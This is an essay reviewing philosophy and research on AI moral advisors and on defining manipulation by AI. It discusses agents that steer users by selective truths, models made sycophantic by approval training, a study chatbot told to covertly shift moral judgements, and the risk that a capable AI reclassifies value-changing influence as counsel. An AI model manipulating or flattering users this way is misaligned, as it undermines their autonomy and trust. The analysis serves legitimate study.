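He also wants the assistant to have no human or animal form and not to imitate emotions, because users who grow attached to it could become dependent on it or easier to manipulate. Day, the chatbot that played a curious friend, would not meet these requirements.

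Not everyone would enjoy talking to SocrAI. Ruth, for example, may just want an answer at midnight, when Tom is texting her every ten minutes. Lara notes that the people Socrates questions in Plato's early dialogues often become tense and hostile. In a later dialogue, Socrates compares himself to a midwife who helps others give birth to their own ideas, and Lara hopes that users will be more cooperative if the assistant behaves this way. But he concedes that it will mainly suit people who already agree with Socrates that the unexamined life is not worth living.

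### Whether questions can be neutral

Lara says that SocrAI is neutral about what is right and committed only to good reasoning: consistent arguments, precise concepts and accurate facts. He considers the objection that it would therefore train clever arguers with no morals, and replies that these standards alone would rule out many widely accepted moral positions.

He may be right, since Ruth's argument that everyone pads their expenses would soon fail under questioning. But a well-informed egoist who reported friends only when it helped his career could pass every test of logic and fact. Lara accepts that several incompatible moral views will survive the questioning, and considers this a proper result of letting people decide for themselves.

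Lang doubts that a questioner can be completely open about values, because something has to determine which questions it asks. The assistant could ask Ruth who will suffer if she says nothing, or what Tom has done for her over the years. Both are fair questions, but her picture of the situation would depend heavily on which one the assistant spent more time on. The virtual reality has the same problem, because somebody has to decide whether she spends those ten minutes as the junior colleague or as Tom.

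Lara's own standards also include a moral commitment that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal point of view that considers everyone's beliefs and interests equally. Some people who put their friends first would say that this biases the questioning against them from the start.

Lang concludes that it is better for an assistant to question people based on their own values than to only pretend to be open. But a personalised agent has to choose which questions to ask. If its record says that Ruth wants to be braver, it will probably ask about her courage rather than about Tom's children.

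The objection shows that the assistant isn't neutral, but SocrAI's questions may still leave Ruth freer than a recommendation would, because she can answer a slanted question by saying that it misses the point. Lara would let users pause the conversation to ask where the assistant's information comes from. It would also be sensible to let them ask why it chose a question and what someone who disagreed would have asked instead.

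### Reasoning with a record of the user

Lang's answer to the Anchoring Problem is co-reasoning, in which the agent has more authority than an assistant that flatters its user but less than one that decides for her. The agent contributes what it finds by comparing her behaviour over months or years, and she adds what she knows about herself and about life outside the conversation, which the agent mostly has to learn from her.

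Suppose Ruth told her agent last autumn that she had once kept quiet while a manager bullied a colleague. She was ashamed and wanted to become someone who speaks up. Tonight she tells the agent that loyalty now matters more to her than rules, and asks it to change its record of her values.

Lang's agent expects people to be consistent over time. If Ruth held a value in the autumn but no longer seems to, it asks her what has changed. It can ask this without concluding that she is wrong.

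The agent then has to explain why it doubts her, perhaps by showing her what she said in the autumn, and Ruth has to explain why she believes her values have changed. Lang doesn't ask her to defend the new value, but he acknowledges that people may end up doing so when they explain why they dropped the old one.

Ruth's view changed a lot overnight, a few hours after Tom begged her to keep quiet, so the agent can ask her to explain the change more fully than if she had drifted towards this view over a year.

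Lang gives examples of questions an agent might ask a user who has given up a demanding moral theory. What was he thinking and feeling when he heard its advice? Why does the theory no longer seem correct? Have his beliefs seemed too demanding before, and did he live up to them then?

Ruth might reply that the bullied colleague needed protecting and that she never meant to report every broken rule. In that case, the record was too crude, and the agent should correct it. But her answer would also give her a reason to reconsider whether the junior colleague needs protecting too. Or she might admit that nothing has changed except that she can't face Tom.

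The duty to give reasons is harder for the agent to meet. Lang says its explanations should be faithful to how it works. A language model's account of itself may be inaccurate, so he points to new tools that let people inspect what happens inside a model. Without these tools, Ruth has to explain herself to an agent that may not be able to explain itself to her. She can at least check dated entries against her own memory, so the agent should rely on them more than on general claims about her character.

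Ruth also has a practical reason to be careful about what she tells the agent. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) warns that employers, the police and divorce lawyers would want to see a record of someone's moral views and past actions. Her conversation contains an accusation against Tom and proof that she knew what he did. If the agent is on her work laptop, she would be unwise to think aloud with it.

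### Whether the burden of proof is pressure

Lang describes these demands as constructive friction, since Ruth remains free to protect Tom whatever the record says.

But this still puts pressure on Ruth. She is upset and tired, while the agent has perfect recall and can continue all night. The easiest way for her to end the conversation is to agree that she hasn't changed. Asking whether she has risen to the occasion before also implies that she should do so now.

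Ruth also has to defend a change in her values but not a value she has kept out of habit. If she had wanted to protect Tom from the start, and her record had described her as loyal above all, the agent would have had much less reason to question her. Lang mentions that there might be some reason to conserve existing outlooks, but he doesn't argue for it.

If the agent refuses to update the record, its later advice will still aim at making Ruth someone who speaks up. She did what she wanted about Tom, but the agent may keep bringing up courage for months.

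On the other hand, a good friend who remembered last autumn would also ask Ruth what had changed, and she might be grateful later. The agent pushes her to explain herself, which is better than pushing her toward a particular conclusion, as long as it would accept an explanation it didn't expect.

Some limits would make the pressure easier to defend. Lang suggests that, unless users choose otherwise, the agent should keep its influence low by using only text and stating facts in the least biasing way it can. He also recognises that isolated, impressionable people and those who consult it constantly are at greater risk. Letting Ruth mark an entry as disputed would help, because the agent could then no longer use it as settled evidence in later advice. If the agent questions sudden changes in values, it should also occasionally question values that haven't changed in years.

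### A right answer without the reasons

Suppose the agent skips all this and tells Ruth to give Tom until Friday and then report him. Suppose also that this is the right thing to do, and that she does it only because the agent said so. Philosophers call this moral deference, and many think something has gone wrong even though Ruth acted correctly.

Ruth cannot apply the answer to other cases. Landes and colleagues draw on the philosopher Alison Hills, who distinguishes knowing that something is wrong from understanding why. If Ruth understood that the deadline gives Tom a chance to put things right without leaving the junior colleague to take the blame, she could work out what to do when a different friend lies to a client. Because she knows only that the answer was Friday, she has to ask her agent again. And when Tom asks how she could do this to him, she can only tell him that her agent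 recommended it.

An action may also be worth less morally if a person takes it only because an AI recommends it, without understanding why it is right. O'Neill and colleagues discuss Philip Nickel's view that acting morally requires recognising what morality demands and why. In their example, Flora is deciding whether to eat a meat dish her grandmother has prepared for her. Eating it is the best choice, but if Flora does so only because her AI assistant recommends it, without seeing that it would show respect for her grandmother's efforts, Nickel would say she may not have acted morally at all.

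Another argument, from Iskra Fileva, is that everyone owes it to others to use their own moral judgement, because communities work out what is right together. People who always defer free-ride on those who do the thinking, and if everyone defers, nobody will notice when the authority is wrong. This is a serious concern if one company's model advises millions of people.

People who let a device make their moral decisions don't practise making them, and may also gradually get worse at it. Philosophers following Shannon Vallor call this moral deskilling. Landes and colleagues compare it to navigation, citing a 2020 study by Dahmani and Bohbot that linked habitual GPS use to poorer spatial memory. A driver can reasonably trade navigation skills for others, but Vallor thinks someone who couldn't act justly without a machine would be diminished as a person.

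The comparison with GPS makes the worry plausible, but it isn't evidence that moral advice has this effect. Landes and colleagues also mention research on professional players of the board game Go, who played better after observing how AI systems play. The drivers followed directions, while the players studied moves they would later have to make themselves. A moral advisor could produce either result, depending on how people used it.

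Some deference also seems harmless. Many of Giubilini and Savulescu's examples concern people who know what they value but lack facts, such as which eggs are really free-range. Ruth loses nothing important if she trusts her agent about the date of the audit. O'Neill and colleagues allow that people may sometimes defer on moral questions too, perhaps when little is at stake, or when they can't resolve a hard question and reasonably expect that someone else can. They add that this may depend on whether people can hold the advisor responsible, which is difficult with an AI.

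These arguments also largely leave out everyone else involved. The junior colleague will be glad if Ruth does the right thing, whether or not Ruth understands why it is right. As Liu and colleagues note, an AI advisor is least controversial for utilitarians, who care mainly about results. If the auditors were coming tomorrow morning, an agent that kept asking Ruth what she meant by betrayal would let down someone affected by her decision.

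O'Neill and colleagues distinguish between help before a moral problem arises and help on the spot. An agent could give Ruth practice cases suited to her job, such as a colleague's suspicious receipts, long before she met a real one. In an emergency, it could then advise her directly with less risk that she would never learn to manage without it.

### Inspiration and authority

Landes and colleagues argue that designers should build advisors that inspire their users rather than act as authorities. They illustrate the difference with two people, Rahij and Sonja, who are thinking of going for a walk. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, in which case she has to trust him, or he can point at the window and let her see for herself.

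An authority machine would tell Ruth to report Tom. An inspiration machine might ask whether she would feel the same if the junior colleague were her friend and Tom were a stranger. If she realises that she wouldn't, she has learned something that doesn't depend on trusting the machine. Landes and colleagues classify the artificial moral advisor as an authority machine and the Socratic assistant as an inspiration machine.

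A machine's phrasing doesn't settle which kind it is. "Are you sure you want to cover up a theft?" is a question, but Ruth would probably hear it as an order. "Reporting him is right because the company's rules matter more than friendship" is an assertion, but it could start her thinking about whether they do. Landes and colleagues therefore consider it just as important that the user treat what the machine says as something to think about.

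That attitude is hard to produce. Ruth will obey the agent if she trusts it too much and ignore it if she trusts it too little. Some lawyers, for example, have trusted chatbots so much that they filed chatbot-written briefs without checking them. In an example from Landes and colleagues, two coworkers ask Sonja whether she ran the right statistical tests on her data. She laughs off the one who makes the same joke every time she writes a paper, but she has good reason to check when the question comes from the one who knows a lot about statistics. An inspiration machine needs to be credible enough that people check their reasoning, but not so credible that they stop checking.

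Landes and colleagues also think inspiration requires less of its source. The joke about Sonja's statistics could lead her to find a real mistake that the joker didn't know about. They conclude that people can learn moral truths from an AI this way without worrying about its expertise or intentions.

This is too optimistic. Sonja can check her statistics against the data, but a moral argument can seem convincing and still be bad. An agent that decides what to point out to Ruth also decides what to leave out. If it told her only about Tom's divorce, she could still feel that she had worked everything out for herself.

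O'Neill and colleagues also want AI systems to give people reasons, but doubt that the systems can easily do so. The processes behind a recommendation may be too complex for anyone to follow, and may not translate into moral concepts. If the system can't supply adequate reasons and the user can't find any herself, she ends up with a belief she can't defend.

For Ruth's question about Tom, this is less of a problem than it seems. If the agent mentions that the junior colleague could take the blame, that is a good reason to act whether or not it influenced the agent's recommendation. Ruth can judge it for herself, and O'Neill and colleagues agree that her decision would then rest on her own reasons. The problem is bigger when the agent tells her that she doesn't really value loyalty. That is a claim about her, so she needs to know what the agent actually based it on.

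### Trying the designs on people

Giubilini and Savulescu, Lara, and Lang all support their designs with philosophical argument and report no trials with users. Some of the technical obstacles have since shrunk. In 2021 Lara considered conversation with virtual assistants slow and at times ineffective, and looked to GPT-3, an early language model, and Project Debater, an IBM system that argues with people. Today's chatbots converse fluently. But Lara warned that such systems are designed to argue convincingly, and that developers would have to redirect them towards helping people reason.

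A system can also sound like a good moral thinker without helping anyone think. Lang describes DigiDan, a version of GPT-3 that Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People who had read Dennett, from undergraduates to specialists, couldn't reliably tell his real answers to questions from DigiDan's. The study involved human participants, but it tested only whether DigiDan could pass for Dennett, and none of them brought it a problem like Ruth's.

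Giubilini and Savulescu presented IBM's Watson, which recommended treatments to doctors, as an example of what advisory software could do. But Liu and colleagues report that Watson gave some unsafe and incorrect cancer advice, and that IBM shelved the project in 2020. Watson's only goal was to maximise the time patients lived free of disease, so it couldn't account for patients who cared more about something else.

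Liu and colleagues still think medicine is a better place to start than everyday life, because doctors already share a framework of four principles: respecting the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and acting justly. Ruth and Tom don't share a framework like this. Even in medicine, the advisor would have to balance conflicting principles, and doctors who relied on it could lose skill.

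A useful trial of the three designs would have to measure more than whether people liked the conversation or made the choice the researchers preferred. Researchers could give some people a recommendation, others Socratic questions and others co-reasoning, then test them all a month later on a new case without AI. If those who had received recommendations were worse at explaining their decisions, that would support the worry about deference. The researchers would also need to ask people for arguments against their own view, since someone who had heard only one side might still explain it very well.

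## How manipulation differs from counsel

An agent that gives good reasons can still steer its user by choosing which ones to give. Suppose a woman asks her agent about care homes for her father, and it describes three where inspectors found neglect. Everything it tells her is true, but it leaves out the eleven nearby homes that passed inspection, because its aim is to keep her father at home. Most people would call this manipulation. If it had described all fourteen, they would call it counsel, which is acceptable influence such as informing, explaining or arguing openly.

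This pair is easy to tell apart, but philosophers disagree about what distinguishes manipulation from counsel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative, including charm, guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and making someone doubt her own judgement. None of them is honest argument or force, but they otherwise have little obviously in common.

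### Four accounts of manipulation

One popular answer is that manipulation is hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Covert here means that she isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it.

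Framing can influence a choice without any false statement. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says that 90% of patients survive it than if he says that 10% die. A patient who hears only the first figure can't guard against an effect she hasn't noticed.

But some manipulation is not hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk borrows an example from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous, and all weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice may know exactly what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels. Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reply that this isn't manipulation: if she could have resisted, a bad reason persuaded her, and if she couldn't, her father coerced her. Neither description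 seems right, because he left her free to go but made her feel that going would be cruel.

Klenk also objects that on this account, a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride hasn't manipulated her if she notices what he is doing. Whether he did anything manipulative would then depend on how alert she was. This objection is weaker, because Susser and colleagues can say that he tried to manipulate her and failed.

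A second account holds that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without thinking about it, if such advertisements worked as well as people imagine. Taken literally, though, the account misses almost all other manipulation, including Janice's case, since she thought about her parents' fear all weekend. If the account is read more broadly, to cover every influence that isn't rational, it includes too much. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking may tell smokers nothing new, and asking "how would you feel if someone did that to you?" appeals partly to feeling, but neither is obviously manipulative.

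Manipulation may also use reason. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* discusses Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because he thinks these will win the election. If he is manipulating them, he does it without bypassing their reason.

In Robert Noggle's 1996 account, manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires, emotions or attention go wrong. A belief goes wrong if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it settles on something that matters less to the choice. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, for example, Iago manipulates Othello by feeding him false beliefs and groundless jealousy.

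Nagging is harder for Noggle's account to explain, because a teenager who asks for a new phone forty times can get his mother to give in without causing her any false belief or unsuitable emotion. In 2025 Noggle widened his account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, and argued that people who give in to pressure make the mistake of acting against their better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this will convince other philosophers. Every parent who buys the phone would have to be acting against their better judgement, including those who reasonably decide that peace is worth the money.

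Philosophers also disagree about whose standards matter. The 1996 version uses the manipulator's own standards, which is why *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) calls it influencer-centred. On this account, a demagogue who sincerely shares the rage he stirs up would not be manipulating anyone. Other philosophers avoid this result by asking whether the rage really is unwarranted.

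Klenk himself argues that manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something and doesn't care whether his method reveals to her any reasons she has for it. In another of Gorin's examples, a man competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, hoping that she will relapse. He hides nothing, but he cares only whether his method works, not whether she has any reason to drink.

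Klenk's definition is too broad to serve as a list of what to forbid. He accepts that it includes parents who hurry a small child along without explaining why, and perhaps coercion as well. He treats "manipulation" as a morally neutral word and suspects that manipulation is often permissible. Suppose a user asks her agent to play loud music at six to get her out of bed. The agent picks the song that works best, without trying to show her why she should get up. On Klenk's definition this is manipulation, although she asked for it and would thank the agent. The definition is still useful for finding influences that deserve a closer look.

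If manipulation isn't wrong by definition, something else must make it wrong when it is wrong. Philosophers have suggested that it harms people, undermines their autonomy, or treats them as devices to operate. However, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, by Klenk and Jeff Hancock, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims online manipulation undermines people's autonomy needs evidence for it.

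An agent can also manipulate a user while serving the user's own goals. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. This may be justified on balance, but helping her without manipulation would still have been better. The same goes for an agent that frightens the lapsed vegetarian away from lamb because she once said she wanted to give up meat.

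### When the influence comes from software

These accounts mostly concern people who influence one another on purpose. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, asked how an AI system might manipulate people when its designers never meant it to. They analysed the question through four features, each of which turned out to be hard to use:

- **Incentive.** Training rewards the system for changing what people believe, want or do. Researchers can look for this by drawing a diagram of causes. If a path runs from the system's actions through the user's state of mind to its reward, the incentive exists. But a system may never act on an incentive, and one with random settings could manipulate somebody by fluke without having one.
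- **Intent.** Observers can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require consciousness, but researchers don't agree on how to measure it. Leaving intent out also has a cost, because the definition would then cover a harmful trick that a system tried once at random.
- **Covertness.** The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Most people know very little about how any AI system works, so it is unclear which gaps in their knowledge matter.
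- **Harm.** The influence leaves the person worse off than she would otherwise have been. But people change all the time without manipulation, often for the better, and whether a new political opinion is a harm is itself a political question.

Some researchers avoid the question of harm by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would condemn a program that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn, since its whole purpose is to change what students believe. They don't settle on a definition, but they think influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation.

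A few months later, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) used incentive, intent and covertness to interpret the Act's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but warned that covertness is only a proxy for manipulation and sometimes a misleading one. In philosophy, Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* replaces the requirement of intent with "non-accidental influence", so that the discussion can include recommender systems and generative AI.

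Experimenters, however, have kept close to the hidden-influence account. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her. This definition works in a laboratory, where researchers can give a system a secret objective and measure whether users' beliefs move towards it, but it is less helpful when nobody has given the system such an objective.

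### Manipulation that nobody planned

Training on approval could produce a system that manipulates people without planning to. If raters slightly prefer answers that take their side, a model trained on their ratings can become sycophantic. Similarly, the bee orchid looks like a female bee, and male bees try to mate with it. Nobody planned this deception. It evolved because flowers that attracted more bees left more offspring.

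Carroll and colleagues think that unconstrained training on approval probably gives a model an incentive to get approval by any means that work. They mention the suggestion that models sound authoritative even when they are wrong because confident wording fooled the people who rated their answers. A system that learns from the results of many steps has more opportunities to manipulate people than one that learns from single replies. A single recommendation can't make someone addicted to a website, but a long series might.

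People can also manipulate one another without planning to. In Kate Manne's example, Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, which is plausibly why she gives them, though she doesn't consciously intend it. Marcia Baron thinks manipulation requires no more intent than aiming to get one's way and being reckless about how.

Noggle's 1996 account doesn't cover the agreeable model, because manipulation has to be an attempt and the model isn't attempting anything. The hidden-influence account fits better, since users can't see what training rewarded, but "exploiting" a weakness suggests that somebody has noticed the weakness. If manipulation is whatever bypasses reason, intent doesn't matter, and the model manipulates its user whenever its flattery, rather than her own judgement, moves her. Klenk's account fits best, at least if a model trained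 to win approval counts as aiming at it, because nothing in that training checks whether agreement gives the user a reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another possibility, that the fault lies with the designers. A system could be manipulative because its designers took too little care to prevent it, even if they wished its users well. This answer is the most useful in practice, because a company can change how it trains a model and can be held responsible for failing to do so. It also doesn't require deciding whether the model has aims.

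### Four test cases

The agent that described only the three neglectful homes told the daughter true facts but hid its selection from her, so it manipulated her on the hidden-influence account. It also tried to make her more afraid of care homes than the evidence justifies, which is manipulation on Noggle's account. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone keeps a friend off a plane by telling him about real crashes. But the agent didn't bypass the daughter's reason, since she reasons well from the facts she has. For Klenk, whether this is manipulation depends on why the agent chose those facts. Neglect is a real reason to be wary, but this agent would have used anything that worked.

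Every advisor has to leave something out, but that doesn't justify an agent leaving things out to manipulate someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers a similar defence of framing with the example of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into people in a crowded subway car but isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The agent can't tell the daughter everything, but it can choose what to tell her by how much it matters to her decision.

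**An apt appeal to compassion.** The daughter is about to choose a home forty miles away because it costs £80 a week less. The agent asks her to picture her father's Sundays there, with none of his friends able to visit. This makes her sad, as it should, because he would be lonely and she hadn't thought of it. Under the broad version of the bypassing account, this is manipulation because the agent appeals to a feeling. Under the other accounts it isn't, which seems right. The political theorist Keith Dowding argues that good persuasion also requires people to appeal only to emotions they share. An agent that feels nothing could then never mention the father's loneliness, which would make it a worse advisor without making it more honest.

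**An announced attempt to persuade.** The agent tells the daughter that it thinks she should choose the home near the park and will try to change her mind. If it then gives its reasons, that is counsel. But suppose it reminds her every night at bedtime that her father could fall before morning. The first reminder might be fair, but by the tenth the agent is adding no information and is relying on her fear and lack of sleep. On the hidden-influence account, this is still not manipulation, because she knows what the agent is doing and why. That conclusion seems wrong, for the same reason as in Janice's case. It would be different if the daughter had asked for the reminders, since people can consent to influence.

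An agent that always agrees with its user can strengthen her beliefs without anyone intending it. For example, a woman might complain to her agent about her brother for three months, and each time it agrees that he is selfish. It would have agreed just as warmly if she had called him generous. By the end she is sure he is selfish, though she has learned nothing new about him.

The table takes the bypassing account in its broad version, Noggle's in the 1996 version, and the third case with the nightly reminders.

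| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Bypasses reason | Noggle | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three true reports of neglect | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Picturing the father's Sundays | No | Yes | No | No |
| Announced, then nightly reminders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three months of agreement | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes, if the agent has an aim |

Noggle and Klenk agree on every case but the last, where they disagree about intent. Their disagreement hardly matters for the daughter, because either way an agent has led her to think worse of her brother than the evidence supports. A rule that required proof of intent would miss one of the likelier ways for a personal agent to mislead its user, so developers should handle the last case as they would manipulation, whatever they call it.

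### Byrnes's sceptical argument

The accounts might disagree because there is nothing exact for them to describe. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues for this in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. An ontology here is a set of basic concepts for dividing up the world. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People call an influence manipulation when they trace an action back to someone else's free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people feel that Bob's will lies behind the action, and that Ahmed was only his instrument.
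2. In this picture, a person's will is a first cause, with nothing further back that explains it. When people do learn of an earlier cause, they feel less free. Someone who knows that her empty stomach is releasing a hormone that makes her want food may feel a little like its puppet.
3. But every desire has earlier causes, in biology, upbringing and circumstances. The picture is therefore incoherent, and it can't supply a line between the desires that are a person's own and those that somebody gave her.
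4. The label also tracks whether people like the result. They tend to say "counsel" when an interaction seems good and "manipulation" when it seems bad. People who get good at changing what others want usually call it inspiration or leadership.
5. So there may be no exact definition of manipulation, or at least none that would help to make AI systems safe.

Byrnes offers the conclusion as his current guess. He worries about AI systems far more capable than today's. The better such a system can predict a person, the less plausible it will find the idea that her choices start with her. It might sincerely hold to a rule against manipulation and still gradually change what she wants, classifying everything it did as helpful counsel.

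The first premise is a claim about psychology, and Byrnes supports it with examples, not experiments. It may well describe how people feel about Bob and the button. But the conclusion is less well supported, because the distinction can hold without free will. Every answer a calculator gives has physical causes, whether it is working or broken, and anyone can still check the sum. Similarly, either a true report about night staffing or two weeks of frightening reminders could cause the daughter to choose a care home. If she is responding to the report, she would have chosen differently had the staffing been worse. The reminders would have worked on her whatever the staffing was like. Noggle's and Klenk's accounts already rely on differences like this, and neither requires an uncaused will.

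The fourth premise is more troubling. The daughter's brother, who wants their father at home, might see the three reports of neglect as useful information. He can test himself by asking whether he would accept three equally selective stories about old people who fell at home. This test catches some bias, but it doesn't help when people disagree about what counts as a good reason. Asking the user afterwards doesn't settle it either, because, as Byrnes points out, someone who has been thoroughly brainwashed will be glad of it.

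One commenter on Byrnes's post thinks an exact notion of manipulation probably does exist. The commenter argues that any mind that solves hard problems has to break them into parts and keep its work on one part from taking over the rest. So a capable mind must already contain something like a rule against its parts manipulating one another, though the commenter admits that we can't learn from this what the rule is. Byrnes replies that people keep one part from taking over simply by remembering the larger goal while they work on it.

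### What a vague concept can support

Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen think manipulation can't be defined exactly. They see it as having a cluster of typical features, such as deception, pressure and playing on weaknesses, none of which is necessary. People can still use concepts like this. Teachers, for example, apply school rules against bullying to clear cases while arguing about the rest. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also doubts that anyone can define manipulation precisely, but he proposes a legal right against it because an approximate definition is enough to pick out the practices that governments should regulate.

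Developers can forbid an agent to lie, invent deadlines or use its record of the daughter's guilt to wear her down, since these are manipulative under nearly any definition. For less obvious cases, Barnhill suggests identifying the specific feature that makes people suspicious and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. An auditor reading the conversation doesn't need a theory of manipulation to see that the agent left out eleven care homes. The daughter can also object to the omission, and the agent can correct it.

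A vague standard is much less reliable as a training target than as a rule for people. A teacher applies the rule against bullying with some sense of its purpose, but training rewards whatever scores well. If the score penalises only obvious manipulation, a system can learn to influence people in ways that are just short of obvious. Byrnes considers several technical ways to avoid needing a definition, and none of them satisfies him.

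The concept also fails when the values themselves change. Suppose that over a year of unhurried conversations, the agent hides nothing from the daughter, tells her nothing false and always explains its reasons, and she comes to care less about old promises and more about having a life of her own. Her brother says the agent has manipulated her, while her best friend says she has finally grown up. To call this manipulation on Noggle's account, someone would have to judge her new desires faulty, which requires knowing what she ought to care about. Another approach is to ask what she would have concluded alone, with ample time and good conditions for thinking, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

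## How far conversations with AI change moral judgements

Nobody can observe what the daughter would have concluded without her agent, but researchers can make a simpler comparison by asking people for a judgement before and after they discuss the question with an AI.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 54 people at the University of Hong Kong for *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* and analysed the results of 53, whose average age was 23. Each participant read eight short descriptions of someone behaving badly. In one, a judge takes a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant. In another, a man loudly tells his wife that the dinner she cooked tastes awful. Participants rated each act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again. About two weeks later, 47 of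 them rated all eight acts a third time.

The chatbot discussed four of the acts with the participant and tried to change the participant's rating of each. It pushed for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. The researchers instructed it to sound neutral, ask questions and raise considerations on one side, without revealing what it was doing. For the other four acts, a second chatbot made small talk on subjects like whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

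| Average rating | Before the chat | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for leniency (the same 26) | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Small talk (the same 26) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Chatbot pushed for leniency (all 47) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk (all 47) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first three rows cover only 26 people because the other 21 had rated every act they discussed at 5 or above, so the chatbot had no low ratings to raise.

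Pushing people to be stricter moved their ratings by about 1.25 points, while pushing them to be more lenient moved their ratings by less than half a point. Neither moved the average rating past the middle of the scale. People who had condemned an act still condemned it afterwards, with ratings of around 7 out of 9.

People also tend to be unsure about these acts. The researchers chose the eight from a pilot study because their ratings for immorality and confidence were close to average, and confidence ranged from about 3.6 to 5.5 out of 9. That makes the title's claim about "moral values" too strong. Someone can judge the man at the dinner table half a point less harshly and still care about kindness as much as before. The daughter has held her view of the promise to her father for years, and five minutes of conversation might change it much less.

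After the chat, the ratings in Teng and colleagues' study seem to have stayed roughly the same over the two weeks. They say that the effect grew, but their tests showed no significant difference between the ratings straight after the chat and the later ones. They base their claim of growth on standardised effect sizes, which are hard to trust because the largest is 2.07 in the paper's abstract and 2.27 in its results.

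The chatbot had less influence on participants' ratings of how much punishment each person deserved. These ratings shifted slightly in its direction straight after the chats, but the overall shift had gone two weeks later. However, for the acts that the chatbot had made people judge more strictly, the average punishment rating rose from 3.23 to 4.25 by the follow-up. The researchers had told the chatbot to target immorality and not punishment, which may explain its weaker effect on punishment. A chatbot that changed Ruth's view of how badly Tom had behaved might not change what she decides to do about his expenses.

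### Persuasion or drift

Extreme answers tend to become less extreme when people answer again, an effect called regression to the mean. A participant who gives the judge an 8 because she read the description in a hurry will probably give him a lower score next time, whatever happens in between. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, so this effect would look the same as persuasion.

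The steady ratings after small talk don't rule this out, because they are averages across acts that people had rated high and acts they had rated low. If the high ratings fell and the low ones rose, the average would stay the same.

Teng and colleagues knew this and split the small-talk acts into those with ratings above 5 and those below. Immediately after the conversation, neither group's ratings had changed significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had tried to change had moved in both directions. So the immediate effect is probably real.

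The two-week effect is less certain. Between the second and third ratings, the small-talk acts that had started above 5 also fell significantly, which the researchers attribute to drift. They point out that the ratings the chatbot had already lowered didn't fall significantly further over the same period, but this doesn't show how much lower those ratings ended up than they would have been without the chatbot. That would require comparing the whole change over two weeks for discussed and undiscussed acts that started equally high, which the paper doesn't report. Its overall persuasion score can't replace this comparison, because it counts movement in the chatbot's direction for the discussed acts but only upward movement for the others.

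Another problem is that the small talk was not about the act. Thinking about the judge for five minutes might soften a harsh rating even without persuasion, because the participant remembers that small towns have few judges, or that the judge could still hand the case over. A chatbot that discussed the same act without taking a side would have shown how much of the change came from the slant.

A fair-minded friend might also push people towards the middle, by mentioning the excuses to someone who was being harsh and the victims to someone who was being lenient. We can't tell from the experiment whether the chatbot was helping in this way or steering people, although its hidden aim makes what it did manipulation on at least one of the philosophers' accounts. Choosing the direction at random for each participant would tell us more. If a chatbot could move people from 7 to 8 as easily as from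 7 to 6, it would be hard to believe that it was just pointing out what they had overlooked.

### Whether people notice

Participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them about equally convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the attempt to influence them.

This is weak evidence, because a participant can enjoy talking to a chatbot while knowing that it is trying to change their mind. It is also odd to compare how convincing a chatbot is about a corrupt judge with how convincing it is about cats. The paper doesn't report asking participants the obvious question, whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds. Some may well have guessed, since they rated the same act before and after a conversation that consistently favoured one side. If so, a few may have changed their ratings to be cooperative, then remembered their second answer two weeks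 later.

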